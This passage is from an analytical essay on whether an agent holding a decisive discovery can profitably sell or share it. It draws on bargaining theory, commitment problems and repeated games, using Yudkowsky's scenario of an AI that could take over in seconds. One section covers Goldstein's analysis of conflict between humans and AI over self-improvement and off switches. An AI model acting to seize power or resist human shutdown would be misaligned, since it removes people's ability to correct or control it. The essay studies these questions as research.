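This requires two buyers who bid against each other, but there is only one in note 96. It also requires someone to check the buyer's profits and enforce the contract after the buyer has succeeded. Finally, Anton and Yao assume that the seller can release its knowledge in any amount, and that each piece raises the chance of success. Half of a five-second trick may be useless to the buyer and so prove nothing, or it may be enough for the buyer to work out the other half.

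When legal protection is weak, the size of an invention affects how much its owner should reveal. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, find an equilibrium in which nobody imitates small inventions, medium ones lead to a kind of implicit licensing, and inventors protect large ones mainly by secrecy. This agrees with Yudkowsky's conclusion, although their reason is the threat of imitation, not conquest.

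### Selling in instalments

Sellers can also reduce the risk by dividing a sale into many small ones. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) shows when a seller does best to give away some information at the start and then sell the rest a little at a time.

Suppose a geologist knows the locations of ten mineral deposits, each worth 100 to a mining company. She reveals the first for free, which shows that her information is good. She then asks for 50 before revealing each of the others, so the company never has to trust her with more than 50 at a time. If the company stops paying, it loses the profit of 50 on each remaining deposit. If she takes a payment and reveals nothing, she loses all the later payments.

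The geologist could still cheat on the last deposit, but she has no reason to, because she can't mine it herself. A holder that competes with its buyer has a reason to take the last payment and withhold the last piece, because doing so also keeps the buyer out of the contest.

Hörner and Skrzypacz's 2010 draft of *Selling Information* describes the information as "divisible hard evidence". The ten deposits fit that description because each is valuable without the others, but a single trick doesn't. If the holder cuts the trick into ten pieces and the first nine are useless without the tenth, almost the entire price depends on the last exchange. If the first five pieces are enough to guess the rest, the buyer stops paying halfway. Ten exchanges may also take too long. At one second each, they would take ten seconds, and the holder could have exploited the discovery alone in five.

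Hörner and Skrzypacz find that even when information can be divided and sold gradually, the seller can get only part of its value. A third party would let the seller get the maximum, but the seller would have to find someone who could see a world-changing discovery without wanting to use it.

### Proving the result and hiding the method

Sometimes a holder can show that a method works without showing the method. Someone who has found a fast way to factor large numbers can factor one that the buyer picks, and the buyer can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Cryptographers have developed a more general tool, the *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it.

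Stephenson and colleagues see two problems with selling a discovery this way. The first is that the buyer learns only about the properties it thought to ask about. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift gets proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol, but the item is an elephant. The buyer could ask more questions, but it would have to know what the item was to know which questions to ask.

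The proof also shows the buyer that the feat is possible. Manhattan Project scientists kept even their results secret, because news of a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered competing programmes away from dead ends. Such news can speed up rediscovery, so a holder that demonstrates its discovery but fails to sell it can end up much worse off than if it had never approached the buyer.

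Even if a proof fully convinces the buyer, the two sides still have to settle whether the buyer pays first or the seller hands over the method first.

### Inspection inside a sealed computer

The main proposal of Stephenson and colleagues is meant to solve the whole problem at once. It uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The seller gives the invention to a software agent inside it, and the buyer gives its own agent a budget. The two agents examine the invention together and bargain over the price. If they agree, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller. If they don't, it deletes everything, including whatever the buyer's agent has learned, so the seller can take the invention back after the trial, as the owner of the bicycle could.

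The agents don't have to be perfect, because the budget limits the loss if the buyer's agent offers too much, and the seller's agent can refuse an offer that is too low. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) examines how agents built on language models respond to evidence about the security of such an enclosure. It notes that the protection depends on both the hardware and the program being as secure as everyone assumes.

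In the model, the agents divide the gain from the sale equally. If the seller could get 70 percent of the invention's value without the buyer, it gets 85 percent with the buyer. If it could get 99 percent alone, roughly as in the five-second case, the price is 99.5 percent of the full value. The buyer must have that money at the time of the sale, so a rival with 1 unit can't buy a share of a million-unit prize this way, however good the hardware is.

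The enclosure can also protect secrets only up to a certain value, because the companies that run the hardware might steal the secret themselves. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among five companies so that at least three would have to conspire to read it. Under assumptions they call somewhat ad hoc, such a conspiracy has about a 4.4 percent chance of being caught, and a company caught stealing loses its entire secure computing business, worth about $7.5 billion. Each conspirator's expected penalty is then about $330 million. Since each would get a third of the secret's value, stealing pays once the secret is worth more than roughly $1 billion.

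The runner-up in note 96 happens to offer the same price for something worth far more. At the same odds, protecting a secret worth a trillion dollars would require each company to risk losing more than seven trillion. No loss of business would deter a company that expected to control everything within five seconds of the theft. For secrets above the limit, Stephenson and colleagues suggest disclosing only as much as the enclosure can protect, but this again requires that the holder can divide the discovery.

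The buyer's agent is itself a program, so Yudkowsky's imaginary trick for making a program superintelligent might work on the agent sent to inspect it. The enclosure would then have to hold something much more capable than anything its designers had tested it against.

### Buyers who become sellers

After a sale, the buyer can resell the discovery to others. In Arrow's words, "any one purchaser can destroy" the seller's monopoly, because copying information costs almost nothing. He concluded that without legal protection, the original possessor can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information rather than selling it. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion half a century later by a different route. Arrow added that this monopoly may not be worth much to the possessor if others could exploit the information better.

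*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) works out how much resale costs the seller. In its model, a seller and several buyers meet in pairs at random times and bargain over the price. Suppose there are two buyers, and the information is worth $100 to each. If they can't resell it, each pays $50. If they can, then once one has bought it, the other can get it from either that buyer or the original seller. Each of these two sellers knows that if it doesn't sell now, the other may sell first.

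The price falls further when people meet more often. If everyone discounts future gains at 5 percent a year, the second buyer pays about $4.50 when each pair meets once a year on average, and about 10 cents when each pair meets once a week. The first buyer can foresee this, so it would rather wait and buy second. If both buyers wait, the seller earns almost nothing.

The seller can do better by choosing one buyer to go first and refusing to deal with the other until the first has paid. The first buyer then gains nothing by waiting and pays about $50. But this works only once, so Ali and colleagues conclude that the seller can never get more than the information is worth to one buyer.

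They also find that the seller can avoid this problem by first selling a token that has no value of its own. If there are two buyers, the seller offers one token, and the buyer who doesn't get it must buy the information first, at the high price. The token is worth about $50 because its owner can wait and buy the information for almost nothing. The seller earns nearly $100 in total, as much as if resale were impossible. Nobody has to promise anything, and the seller has no reason to release the information early, since it would lose the payments it hasn't yet collected.

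All of this takes time. Ali and colleagues also assume that a buyer loses nothing when others have the information too, though they cite earlier work by Muto on how such losses can deter buyers from reselling. A rival competing for the million-unit prize would lose in this way. If a third agent joined the contest and the chance that someone succeeds stayed at 90 percent, the rival's expected share would fall from 450,000 to 300,000, so it would resell only for more than 150,000. A third agent with 1 unit to spend couldn't pay that, but a rich one could, and would gain up to 300,000 from the purchase. The original holder would also lose 150,000 from the resale, and nobody would have to compensate it.

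### When the buyer is built differently

The discussion so far has been about a buyer that can use the discovery as soon as it has it. In his local scenario, Yudkowsky assumes that differently built AIs could not use each other's discoveries this quickly. He had already made this claim in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, a post from the 2008 debate.

This is partly true of the language models of 2025 and 2026. These models store what they have learned in billions of numbers that work only together, and engineers can't cut a skill out of one model and paste it into another with a different structure. But most leading models are variants of the same design, the transformer, so a better way of training one will often work on another. Skills can also pass between models through text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that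 it had trained on the output of its own R1 model, which has a different structure. AI agents can also exchange computer programs, which run the same way whichever model wrote them.

Yudkowsky was thinking of AIs that rewrite themselves, which might come to differ from one another much more than today's models do. For current systems, using an improvement usually takes longer than sending it. A company can read a description of a new training method in an afternoon, but training a large model with it can take weeks or months.

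When a discovery is hard for a rival to adapt, the holder would lose less by selling it, but the rival would also pay less for it. Suppose the holder can exploit a trick in five seconds and the rival would need a month to adapt it. The holder could sell without risking its lead, but a rival that understood this would offer nothing, because the contest would be over long before it could use the trick.

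A discovery that takes longer to exploit can be easier to sell if it is moderately incompatible with the buyer's system. If the buyer needs the holder's help for a year to adapt the discovery, the holder can charge for each month of help, and a buyer that stops paying is left with something that only partly works. This lets the holder sell in instalments even if the idea itself can't be divided.

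Incompatibility between companies' models makes a discovery harder to use, whether a rival buys it or steals it, so companies whose models share a design are less protected against theft. A rival that steals a description of a new training method can start using it about as soon as one that paid for it.

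## Whether bargaining can restore the exchange

In the running example, the holder turns down a cash sale because the rival has only 1 unit to pay with. Sharing the discovery would still raise the two agents' expected total from 700,000 to 900,000, and the rival could pay out of its winnings. If we assume for now that both agents will keep their promises, they only have to agree on how to divide the extra 200,000.

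The best-known answer comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published a theory of bargaining in 1950. It starts from the disagreement payoffs, which are 700,000 for the holder and 0 for the rival. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the division that makes the product of the two parties' gains over these payoffs as large as possible. If the holder gets h, the product is

(h − 700,000)(900,000 − h).

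The two factors add up to 200,000 whatever h is, so the product is largest when they are equal. The holder then expects 800,000 and the rival expects 100,000. For this, the holder must receive eight ninths of the prize, or about 89 percent, whichever of them wins it.

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The parties leave no gain unclaimed, and parties in identical positions get equal amounts. The units each party uses to measure its payoffs don't affect the division. Ruling out a division the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose. The conditions don't account for stubbornness or bargaining skill, so a tough rival might get more than 100,000, though never more than 200,000.

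Most of the holder's 800,000 is its disagreement payoff. Chadefaux (2009), in *Negotiating Power*, argues that this is common in international politics, where talks often settle only the small portion that power relations leave open. States therefore work hard to improve their positions before talks begin. The rival in the example could do the same. If it found a way to win 100,000 without a deal, and this lowered the holder's disagreement payoff to 600,000, Nash's rule would give the rival 200,000 instead of 100,000.

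### A payment that comes due too late

The rival can't pay until it has won. If both have the discovery and are equally likely to win, there is a 45 percent chance that the rival will acquire a million units and owe the holder about 889,000. A holder that would honour its own side of the deal has to believe that a victorious rival is at least 75 percent likely to pay in order to expect to do at least as well as it would alone. A rival that cares only about its own resources will pay only if refusing would leave it with less.

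Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Both parties know of a bargain they prefer to none, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses this idea to explain why rational states sometimes fight. War is wasteful, so some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off. For example, suppose two states have equal chances of winning a territory worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. To explain a war between them, we have to explain why they didn't agree on such a division.

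Fearon finds two explanations convincing. Each state may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and have a reason to bluff about them. Or the states may know everything relevant about each other but be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He finds a third explanation, that the prize can't be divided, less persuasive. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisible prizes are also a commitment problem. The states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

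The difficulty is like that of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. A sheriff could enforce the peace. Without one, neither can trust the other, and expecting to meet again doesn't help, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate.

Commitment problems get worse when power is shifting. A state that expects to be stronger next year may sincerely want to avoid war now, and may offer to moderate its future demands. But once it is stronger, it will have no reason to keep that promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have promised restraint in the Balkans, but plainly no one could have enforced that promise, so it wasn't worth proposing. Fearon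 thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but not that it produced the First World War by itself.

Selling a powerful discovery shifts power in the same way, and the seller causes the shift. The deal fails if the rival becomes strong enough that keeping its promise no longer serves its goals, even if the rival isn't unusually dishonest.

### Gradual and abrupt shifts

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that a state will often give up something that makes its opponent stronger, despite the risk of further demands. In the paper's model, two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and the territory a state holds in one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next. In each round, the first state proposes a division, and the second either accepts it or fights.

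Suppose each state has half the territory and its chance of winning a war equals its share. The whole territory yields 1 a year, and a unit next year is worth 0.9 today, so the territory is worth 10. A war costs the second state 2. If it fights now, it expects half of 10, minus 2, which is 3. If it gives up 2 percent of the territory, it gets 0.48 this year from what remains and can still fight next year with a 48 percent chance of winning. Fighting then would be worth 2.8 next year, or 2.52 today, so the total is again 3. The second state gains nothing by fighting over the 2 percent, and it will be in a similar position next year.

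The states in this example never go to war, but the second state can lose everything without ever having had a better option. Fearon finds that this happens when extra territory greatly improves a state's chance of winning a war. When extra territory has little effect, the concessions stop at a rough balance.

Now suppose the 2 percent contains a mountain pass, and losing the pass would cut the second state's chance of winning from 50 percent to 30 percent. Giving up the pass would be worth only 1.38 to the second state, so it would rather fight. If the first state would also rather fight than go without the pass, they go to war. They can't avoid war by trading half the advantage, because whoever holds the pass has all of it.

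A holder with a hundred small improvements might be able to share them one at a time, while each agent checks that it is still getting something in return. Yudkowsky's five-second trick is more like the mountain pass. Even with small improvements, the holder should look beyond the next exchange, because a series of individually acceptable concessions can leave it with very little.

### How large a shift is too large

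Powell gives a condition for when bargaining must break down. Suppose two parties are dividing something worth B in total, counting future benefits, and party 1 is getting stronger. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be the amounts the parties could secure by force at time t, and let δ be the value today of one unit in the next period. The parties can't avoid a fight if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

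The left side is how much party 1's power is about to grow, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, meaning everything the parties would save by not fighting. If the growth is larger than the surplus, party 1 can't credibly promise party 2 enough to keep it from attacking now.

For example, suppose the total is 100, a war destroys a fifth of it, and the parties are so patient that δ is close to 1. Party 1 has a 30 percent chance of winning today, so it can expect 24 from fighting and party 2 can expect 56. The surplus is 20. If party 1's chance is about to rise to 50 percent, it will soon expect 40 from fighting, an increase of 16, which is less than the surplus. Party 2 can then hope for as much as 60 if it waits, which is more than 56, so a peaceful deal is possible. But if party 1's chance is about to rise to 60 percent, it will soon expect 48, an increase of 24, which is more than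 the surplus. Party 2 can then hope for at most 52 if it waits, so it attacks.

In this example, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points. In general, for patient parties, it is d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the total that a war destroys. A small hill or stream on the border therefore probably won't start a war. In Fearon's model, by contrast, any jump in power can cause a war if the parties are patient enough. Powell traces this to the assumption that a war causes a fixed, one-time loss, which becomes negligible compared with an endless future.

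The formula also implies that bargaining is more likely to fail when fighting would destroy little. If fighting would destroy only 1 percent of the total, a shift in power of little more than one percentage point is enough to prevent a settlement. A discovery that lets its user disarm everyone else quickly and with little destruction both shifts power greatly and removes most of the waste that would otherwise give the parties a reason to settle.

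### Bargaining over power itself

Both models leave out an obvious solution, which is for a state that is becoming dangerously strong to give up some of its strength. Fearon mentions this possibility, and Chadefaux (2011) models it in *Bargaining over power*. His two states negotiate over both territory and the resources that determine who would win a war. In the basic version, they never fight, however large or rapid the expected shift in power. The rising state hands over enough of its future strength that it won't be able to exploit the other side, so the other side doesn't have to trust its promises.

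Chadefaux cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States had announced plans for a navy "second to none", and Britain, which still had the largest fleet, could see that it would soon fall behind. The treaty limited the fleets of five countries and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Britain and the United States didn't go to war, but they might have stayed at peace without the treaty. Chadefaux also points out that the most successful cases may leave no trace, because a state that expects its neighbours to react to new ships may never start building them.

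A discovery is harder to give up than a ship, because the holder can't forget what it knows. Chadefaux recognises the problem but thinks it matters less in practice, since knowledge usually needs material resources to be useful. He suggests treating power as a product of material and immaterial capabilities, each raised to some exponent. If both exponents are one half, a discovery that makes the immaterial part four times as large doubles the holder's power. The holder can cancel this by giving up three quarters of its material capabilities, such as factories or computers.

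Giving up material resources to offset the advantage would work for a new way of building ships. If a discovery multiplied the immaterial part by a million, the holder would have to give up all but a millionth of its material resources and be unable to replace them. But Yudkowsky's five-second trick brings molecular nanotechnology, which could presumably make new factories out of almost anything, so giving up the old ones would not offset the advantage.

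Chadefaux finds other limits. A state may be unable to give up exactly the right amount of strength, for example when the question is whether it gets its first nuclear weapon. An impatient rising state may refuse to make large concessions now in return for peace later. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour may become vulnerable to another, and this problem grows with the number of neighbours. Likewise, the holder of a discovery could reassure one rival and then be robbed by another.

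### An attack before the holder has finished

So far, the rival has only been able to buy the discovery or go without it. If it learns what the holder is doing, it may also try to stop the holder or seize the discovery. The rival has little to lose by trying if it expects to have nothing once the holder has finished.

Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of capturing the discovery and leaving the holder without it. Damage from the fighting also lowers the chance of exploiting the discovery from 70 percent to 60, whoever ends up with it. The rival expects to gain 180,000 from attacking and nothing from waiting, so it attacks. The holder's expected gain falls from 700,000 to 420,000.

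The holder could offer the rival 300,000 units of the eventual prize in return for not attacking. If nobody attacks, the holder has a 70 percent chance of winning the prize, so if it kept its promise, it would expect 490,000 units and the rival 210,000. Both would be better off than after an attack. But the payment would come due only after the holder had won, when the rival could no longer threaten it, so this time the rival could not rely on the holder's promise.

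The holder can still offer the discovery itself, which requires no promise. If both have it, each expects 450,000. That is far more than the rival would get from an attack and 30,000 more than the holder would keep after one. A holder that would never have sold the discovery for 1 unit may therefore give it away to avoid an attack. With these numbers, it should do so if the attack has more than a 25 percent chance of success. The rival must be able to check that it has received the whole discovery, or it may attack anyway.

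The cost of keeping the peace could eliminate this small margin. If each agent then had to spend more than 30,000 guarding itself against the other, the holder would prefer to risk the attack. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that if the effort to deter the Soviet Union had to continue indefinitely, the cost "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

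The holder does much better by keeping the discovery secret than under any of these outcomes. Even if an agreement to share the proceeds were binding, the threat of an attack would change the disagreement payoffs to 420,000 and 180,000, and Nash's rule would give the holder 570,000. If the rival never finds out, the holder expects 700,000. The holder therefore has a reason to hide the discovery and to offer a share if hiding fails.

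To bargain, an agent with such a discovery has to convince the rival that it is real, which may tell the rival what to attack. Fearon describes a similar dilemma for Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. The Russians underestimated the Japanese army, and Japan might have got better terms by correcting them. But explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

A holder that expects an attack may strike first. Suppose whichever side attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning, and a war again destroys a fifth of a total worth 100. Each side then expects 52 from attacking first, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Powell treats opening talks as a shift in power, because the side that talks gives the other a chance to attack first.

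If exploitation takes five seconds, the rival has no time to organise an attack, so the holder has no reason to buy it off. If exploitation takes a year, the holder has to include the chance of an attack in its estimate of what exclusive use is worth.

### An application to AI and humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same theory to a possible conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals. He considers only systems with roughly human-level power, because much weaker ones would pose little danger and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. In terms of Powell's formula, the stronger systems would lose almost nothing by fighting.

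Goldstein argues that power is likely to shift quickly because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, and may learn to improve themselves. Humans would then have reason to doubt that a stronger AI would keep an agreement made by a weaker one. Some of the most important disputes would be directly about power, such as whether an AI may improve itself or humans may keep an off switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to improve would shift power somewhat.

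In Fearon's model, bargaining can often handle a limited shift in power, but keeping the shift limited is difficult. Goldstein's evidence for sudden shifts includes a 2022 study in which language models abruptly became able to do tasks they had previously failed. But he also says there is no obvious way to turn test scores into a chance of winning a conflict, so a jump in scores is weak evidence of a comparable jump in power.

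To reduce the danger, Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving AI systems. These limits amount to the negotiation over power that Chadefaux describes, and they face the same problem that nobody can give knowledge back. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they have more to gain from peaceful trade. A discovery that let one side take what it wanted would weaken that incentive.

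### What could make a promise binding

The most familiar remedy is a court. Powell compares states to two companies that would save money by taking their dispute to an arbitrator. Arbitration helps only if the loser can't ignore the decision. A court that can collect 889,000 units from a company with a million may be unable to enforce a ruling against an agent with new weapons. The enforcer has to be stronger than the winner will be after exploiting the discovery, and it must not be tempted to take the discovery for itself.

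The rival could instead leave a deposit with someone and forfeit it if it doesn't pay. Under the Nash division, the deposit has to be worth at least 889,000 to a victorious rival, more than three times the 250,000 for which the holder would have sold the discovery outright. The rival gets the deposit back if it pays, so a deposit can be cheaper in the end, but only a very rich rival could afford one. A poor rival would have to put up something it valued far more than anyone else did, as medieval rulers sometimes did by sending their sons as hostages. Even this may fail if the discovery makes the rival strong enough to take the hostage back.

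The agents could also share control of whatever they need to exploit the discovery. For example, the holder and rival might build one machine that needs both their keys to run and delivers eight ninths of its output to the holder. Chadefaux gives the European Coal and Steel Community as a real example of common control. From 1951, France, West Germany and four other countries placed two industries essential for war under a common High Authority, which could impose fines but had no army to collect them. Chadefaux thinks its monitoring was still valuable because it would have given early warning if a member had started to cheat. Early warning would not help if rearmament took five seconds instead of years.

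Once the holder has committed the discovery to the two-key machine and can no longer proceed alone, either agent can refuse to turn its key unless it gets a larger share. If both disagreement payoffs are now 0, Nash's rule gives each agent 450,000, and a holder who foresaw this would have stayed out of the deal. Shared control therefore has to prevent the agents from renegotiating the deal as well as from breaking it. It is also useless if either agent can copy the discovery and use it elsewhere.

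### Agents that can read each other's code

Another solution, from Yudkowsky's note 98, is for programs to coordinate by reading each other's source code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had already developed a formal version of this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing what to do.

Two farmers could help with each other's harvest. Helping lowers a farmer's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If they choose separately, each does better by staying at home whatever the other does, so both get 0. If each instead submits a program with the rule "help if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise stay at home", both help and each gets 2. A farmer who submitted a different program would get no help and could earn at most 0. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any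 achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself.

Requiring identical programs makes the method fragile, since one extra space in either program would end the cooperation. A more serious problem is that the holder has to know the code it reads is the code the rival is running, and that the rival won't rewrite it after winning. Such rewriting is especially likely if the discovery helps a program improve itself. And if the discovery is part of the holder's own code, showing the rival that code reveals the discovery before the two have a deal.

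The agents could build a single successor that pursues both their goals. Neither would then owe the other anything, because the successor would want to carry out the agreement. They might weight the holder's goals at 8 and the rival's at 1. But if the successor valued additional resources for each goal at a constant rate, it would spend everything on the holder's goals and nothing on the rival's, because each unit moved to the rival's goals would lose 8 and gain only 1.

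The successor could reach the intended division by valuing the resources devoted to each goal by their logarithm, so that each additional unit for a goal counts for less. With weights of 8 and 1, it would then spend eight ninths on the holder's goals and one ninth on the rival's. It could instead draw lots, with an eight-in-nine chance of serving only the holder. If one agent wanted land and the other sea, a simple mixture of their goals would be enough, because the successor could give both what they wanted.

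Each agent must still be able to check that the successor has the agreed goals, and must give up the means to compete with it. A holder that secretly keeps a copy of the discovery can let the successor do the dangerous work and then challenge it.

### Agreements made in advance

The agents may find it easier to agree before either has made the discovery. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of making it first. Without an agreement, the one that does has a 70 percent chance of success, so each expects 0.35V, or 350,000. If they agree that whoever makes the discovery will share it, and that they will split the proceeds equally, each expects half of 0.9V, or 450,000, so both should sign.

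After one of them makes the discovery, it can get 700,000 by working alone but only 450,000 by keeping the agreement, so it wants to withdraw. It may be able to do so quietly by pretending it hasn't found anything.

A different agreement would reduce this temptation. The two agents could decide in advance that the finder will receive eight ninths of the proceeds. Each would be equally likely to end up expecting 800,000 or 100,000, so each would still expect 450,000 when signing. But the finder would now prefer sharing to working alone, provided it trusted the other to pay. The unequal split offers less insurance against losing the race than an equal one, but it makes the winner more willing to go through with the deal. Neither agreement would force the winner to hand over the money.

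The timing of the agreement matters too. If one agent is already 80 percent likely to be first, it expects 560,000 without an agreement, so it won't accept the 450,000 it would get from an equal split. Nash's rule would give it 660,000 and the other agent 240,000. As the race becomes more one-sided, the likely winner needs better terms and the likely loser has less to offer.

An early agreement is most useful if the agents use the time before the discovery to set up ways to enforce it. They can admit inspectors, place deposits and put essential equipment under shared control while neither knows which one these measures will restrain. If they exchange only promises, the agent that makes the discovery will face the same choice it would have faced without them.

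## Whether repeated dealings can restore the exchange

Two agents may keep their promises without a court, deposit or shared machine to enforce them if each expects to need the other again. For example, suppose two firms each make a small discovery every month. If both share, each earns 6 a month. If one withholds its discovery while the other shares, it earns 10 that month and the other earns nothing. After that, neither shares, and each earns 2 a month. The firm that withholds therefore earns 4 more in the first month, but 4 less in every later month, than it would if both kept sharing.

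The choice depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the value today of one unit in the next round. Sharing forever is worth 6/(1 − δ), and withholding is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good if

δ ≥ 0.5.

With a factor of 0.9, for example, sharing is worth 60 and withholding 28. The threat to stop sharing is believable because a firm that expects the other to withhold does better by withholding too.

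The threat works only if the other firm notices the withholding. If a firm could withhold for three months before the other found out, the monthly factor would have to be at least 0.79. An agent that keeps quiet about a discovery may never be caught, since the others may not know it had anything to share.

### A discovery worth more than the relationship

Suppose one of the firms makes a much larger discovery. Withholding it brings 1,000 and ends the relationship, while sharing it brings the usual 6 and lets the relationship continue. The firm shares only if 6/(1 − δ) is at least 1,000, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.994. With a factor of 0.9, sharing is worth only 60 in total, so the firm withholds the discovery.

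A factor of 0.994 a month means valuing a unit a year from now at 93 percent of a unit today. Some patient institutions might meet that standard. But if withholding brought a million units, the required factor would be 0.999994, and a unit nine thousand years from now would have to be worth more than half a unit today.

More partners can help. If the firm has similar relationships with twenty others, and they would all stop dealing with it for exploiting a discovery, its future dealings are worth 1,200 at a factor of 0.9. It would therefore share a discovery worth 1,000. But this assumes that it would still need the twenty firms after exploiting the discovery, which it wouldn't if the discovery let it take what they own.

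The prospect of a large discovery can also weaken cooperation before anyone has made it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, but each round there is a 50 percent chance that a discovery ends the relationship. Next month's dealings are then worth half as much, so the effective factor is 0.45. That is below the 0.5 needed to sustain sharing, so the firms stop sharing even their small discoveries. The large discovery's value of 1,000 doesn't affect this calculation, because whoever finds it gets that value whether or not the firms have shared until then.

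With these payoffs, the firms can keep sharing as long as the chance of such a discovery is no more than about 44 percent a round, so a remote prospect does little harm. A known end date does more. If both firms know that their dealings end in December, neither has anything to lose by withholding that month. They will then withhold in December whatever happens in November, so they have no reason to share in November, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

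### When the temptation changes from month to month

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, studied a similar problem among firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement. If one firm undercuts the others, all of them charge no more than their costs from then on. The undercutting firm takes the whole market for one period, which is worth more in a boom. But the profit it loses afterward depends on average future demand, so that loss is no larger in a boom than at any other time.

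Suppose two firms each earn 50 at the monopoly price in an ordinary period and 150 in a boom. A quarter of periods are booms, and the discount factor is 0.6. A firm that undercuts slightly earns almost double, so it gains about 50 in an ordinary period and about 150 in a boom. The firms can't sustain the monopoly price in booms, because the future profits a cheat would lose are worth less than 150. But if they lower the price in booms until each earns 90, their expected profit is 60 a period. A cheat would then lose future profits worth 90, which is just enough to deter it.

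So the firms still cooperate in booms, but less. Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and full competition. These firms compete in every boom, which lowers the value of cooperating at other times. In the example, the punishment falls from 90 to about 56. If 35 percent of periods were booms, it would fall to about 49, and the firms would fail to cooperate even in ordinary periods.

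A holder whose discovery can't be divided is in the second situation. Firms can reduce the temptation to cheat by lowering a price a few percent, but the holder can't usefully share 60 percent of a five-second trick.

The evidence for the pricing model is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner cite price wars among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, when demand was high. They also found that cement prices tended to move against the business cycle, although cement output moved with it. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a test on manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions. But prices in industries with high profit margins moved against the cycle more than prices in other industries, as the model predicts.

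### Rivals who need each other's next idea

A firm that withholds an idea loses its rival's goodwill, and may also lose the rival's next idea if that idea would have built on the withheld one. Economists have modelled this as a conversation in which two competitors take turns improving a design, and each must hear the other's latest improvement before making the next.

Suppose two firms compete for 30 percent of their customers, and each has the other 70 percent of its customers to itself. One firm has an idea worth 100. If it keeps the idea, it gains 30 from the contested customers. If it shares the idea, there is a 50 percent chance that the other firm replies with an improvement worth 80. Each later reply also has a 50 percent chance of following, and is worth 80 percent of the one before. The expected value of all these improvements is about 67, but the firm can profit from them only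 among the 70 percent of customers it has to itself, which leaves about 47. Since this is more than the 30 it would gain by keeping the idea, the firm shares it.

In general, the firms keep talking if the chance of a further idea, multiplied by its relative value, is at least the share of customers they compete for. Here the product is 0.4, so they would stop talking if they competed for half their customers.

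The firms would also stop sharing ideas if each could have its next idea without the other's help. A firm could then give the other a useless idea, still receive good ones in return, and be found out only after the conversation had ended, when the other could no longer punish it by withholding ideas. In the original example, a firm notices that the other has withheld something and stops sharing.

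An idea spreads less widely as it improves. Suppose the two firms finish their conversation with two ideas, worth 180 together. One of the firms could now approach a third, which competes with it for another 30 percent of its customers. It would have to give away both ideas at once, losing 54 among those customers, in return for further improvements worth only about 37 to it. It would therefore stay silent, although it would have spoken if it had only one idea to give away.

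Yudkowsky's five-second trick is at the far end of this scale. Whoever has it needs no reply from anyone, so the chance of getting another useful idea has no value to them.

### Know-how trading among steelmakers

Steel minimills melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. About forty American firms ran minimills in the 1980s, and many competed directly. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel 1988) describes interviews with managers at eleven of these firms. Ten of the eleven routinely traded technical know-how they regarded as their own property, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers without charge or sent staff to help set up its equipment.

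A trade usually began when an engineer with a problem phoned another engineer he had met at a conference. The second engineer refused to help if the answer seemed vital to his own firm's position. He answered if it seemed useful but not crucial, and if the caller seemed likely to be able to help him one day. Nobody kept count of favours, but people felt strongly that they should return them. A manager at Bayou Steel said that how much his firm told others depended on what the others knew.

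The eleventh firm, Quanex, allowed no plant visits and traded nothing. Von Hippel included it because other managers had named it as an exception. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some of them disputed this. It also said its real competitors were specialty steel makers, among whom secrecy was normal.

Von Hippel (1986), in *Cooperation Between Competing Firms*, calculated that if only half of all minimills traded know-how, the chance of finding so many traders in his sample would be less than 1 percent. But he chose four of the firms because they were the largest. Six others were drawn at random, and if half the industry traded, the chance that all six did would be about 1.6 percent. That is still good evidence that trading was common, though it relies on what the firms said about themselves in interviews.

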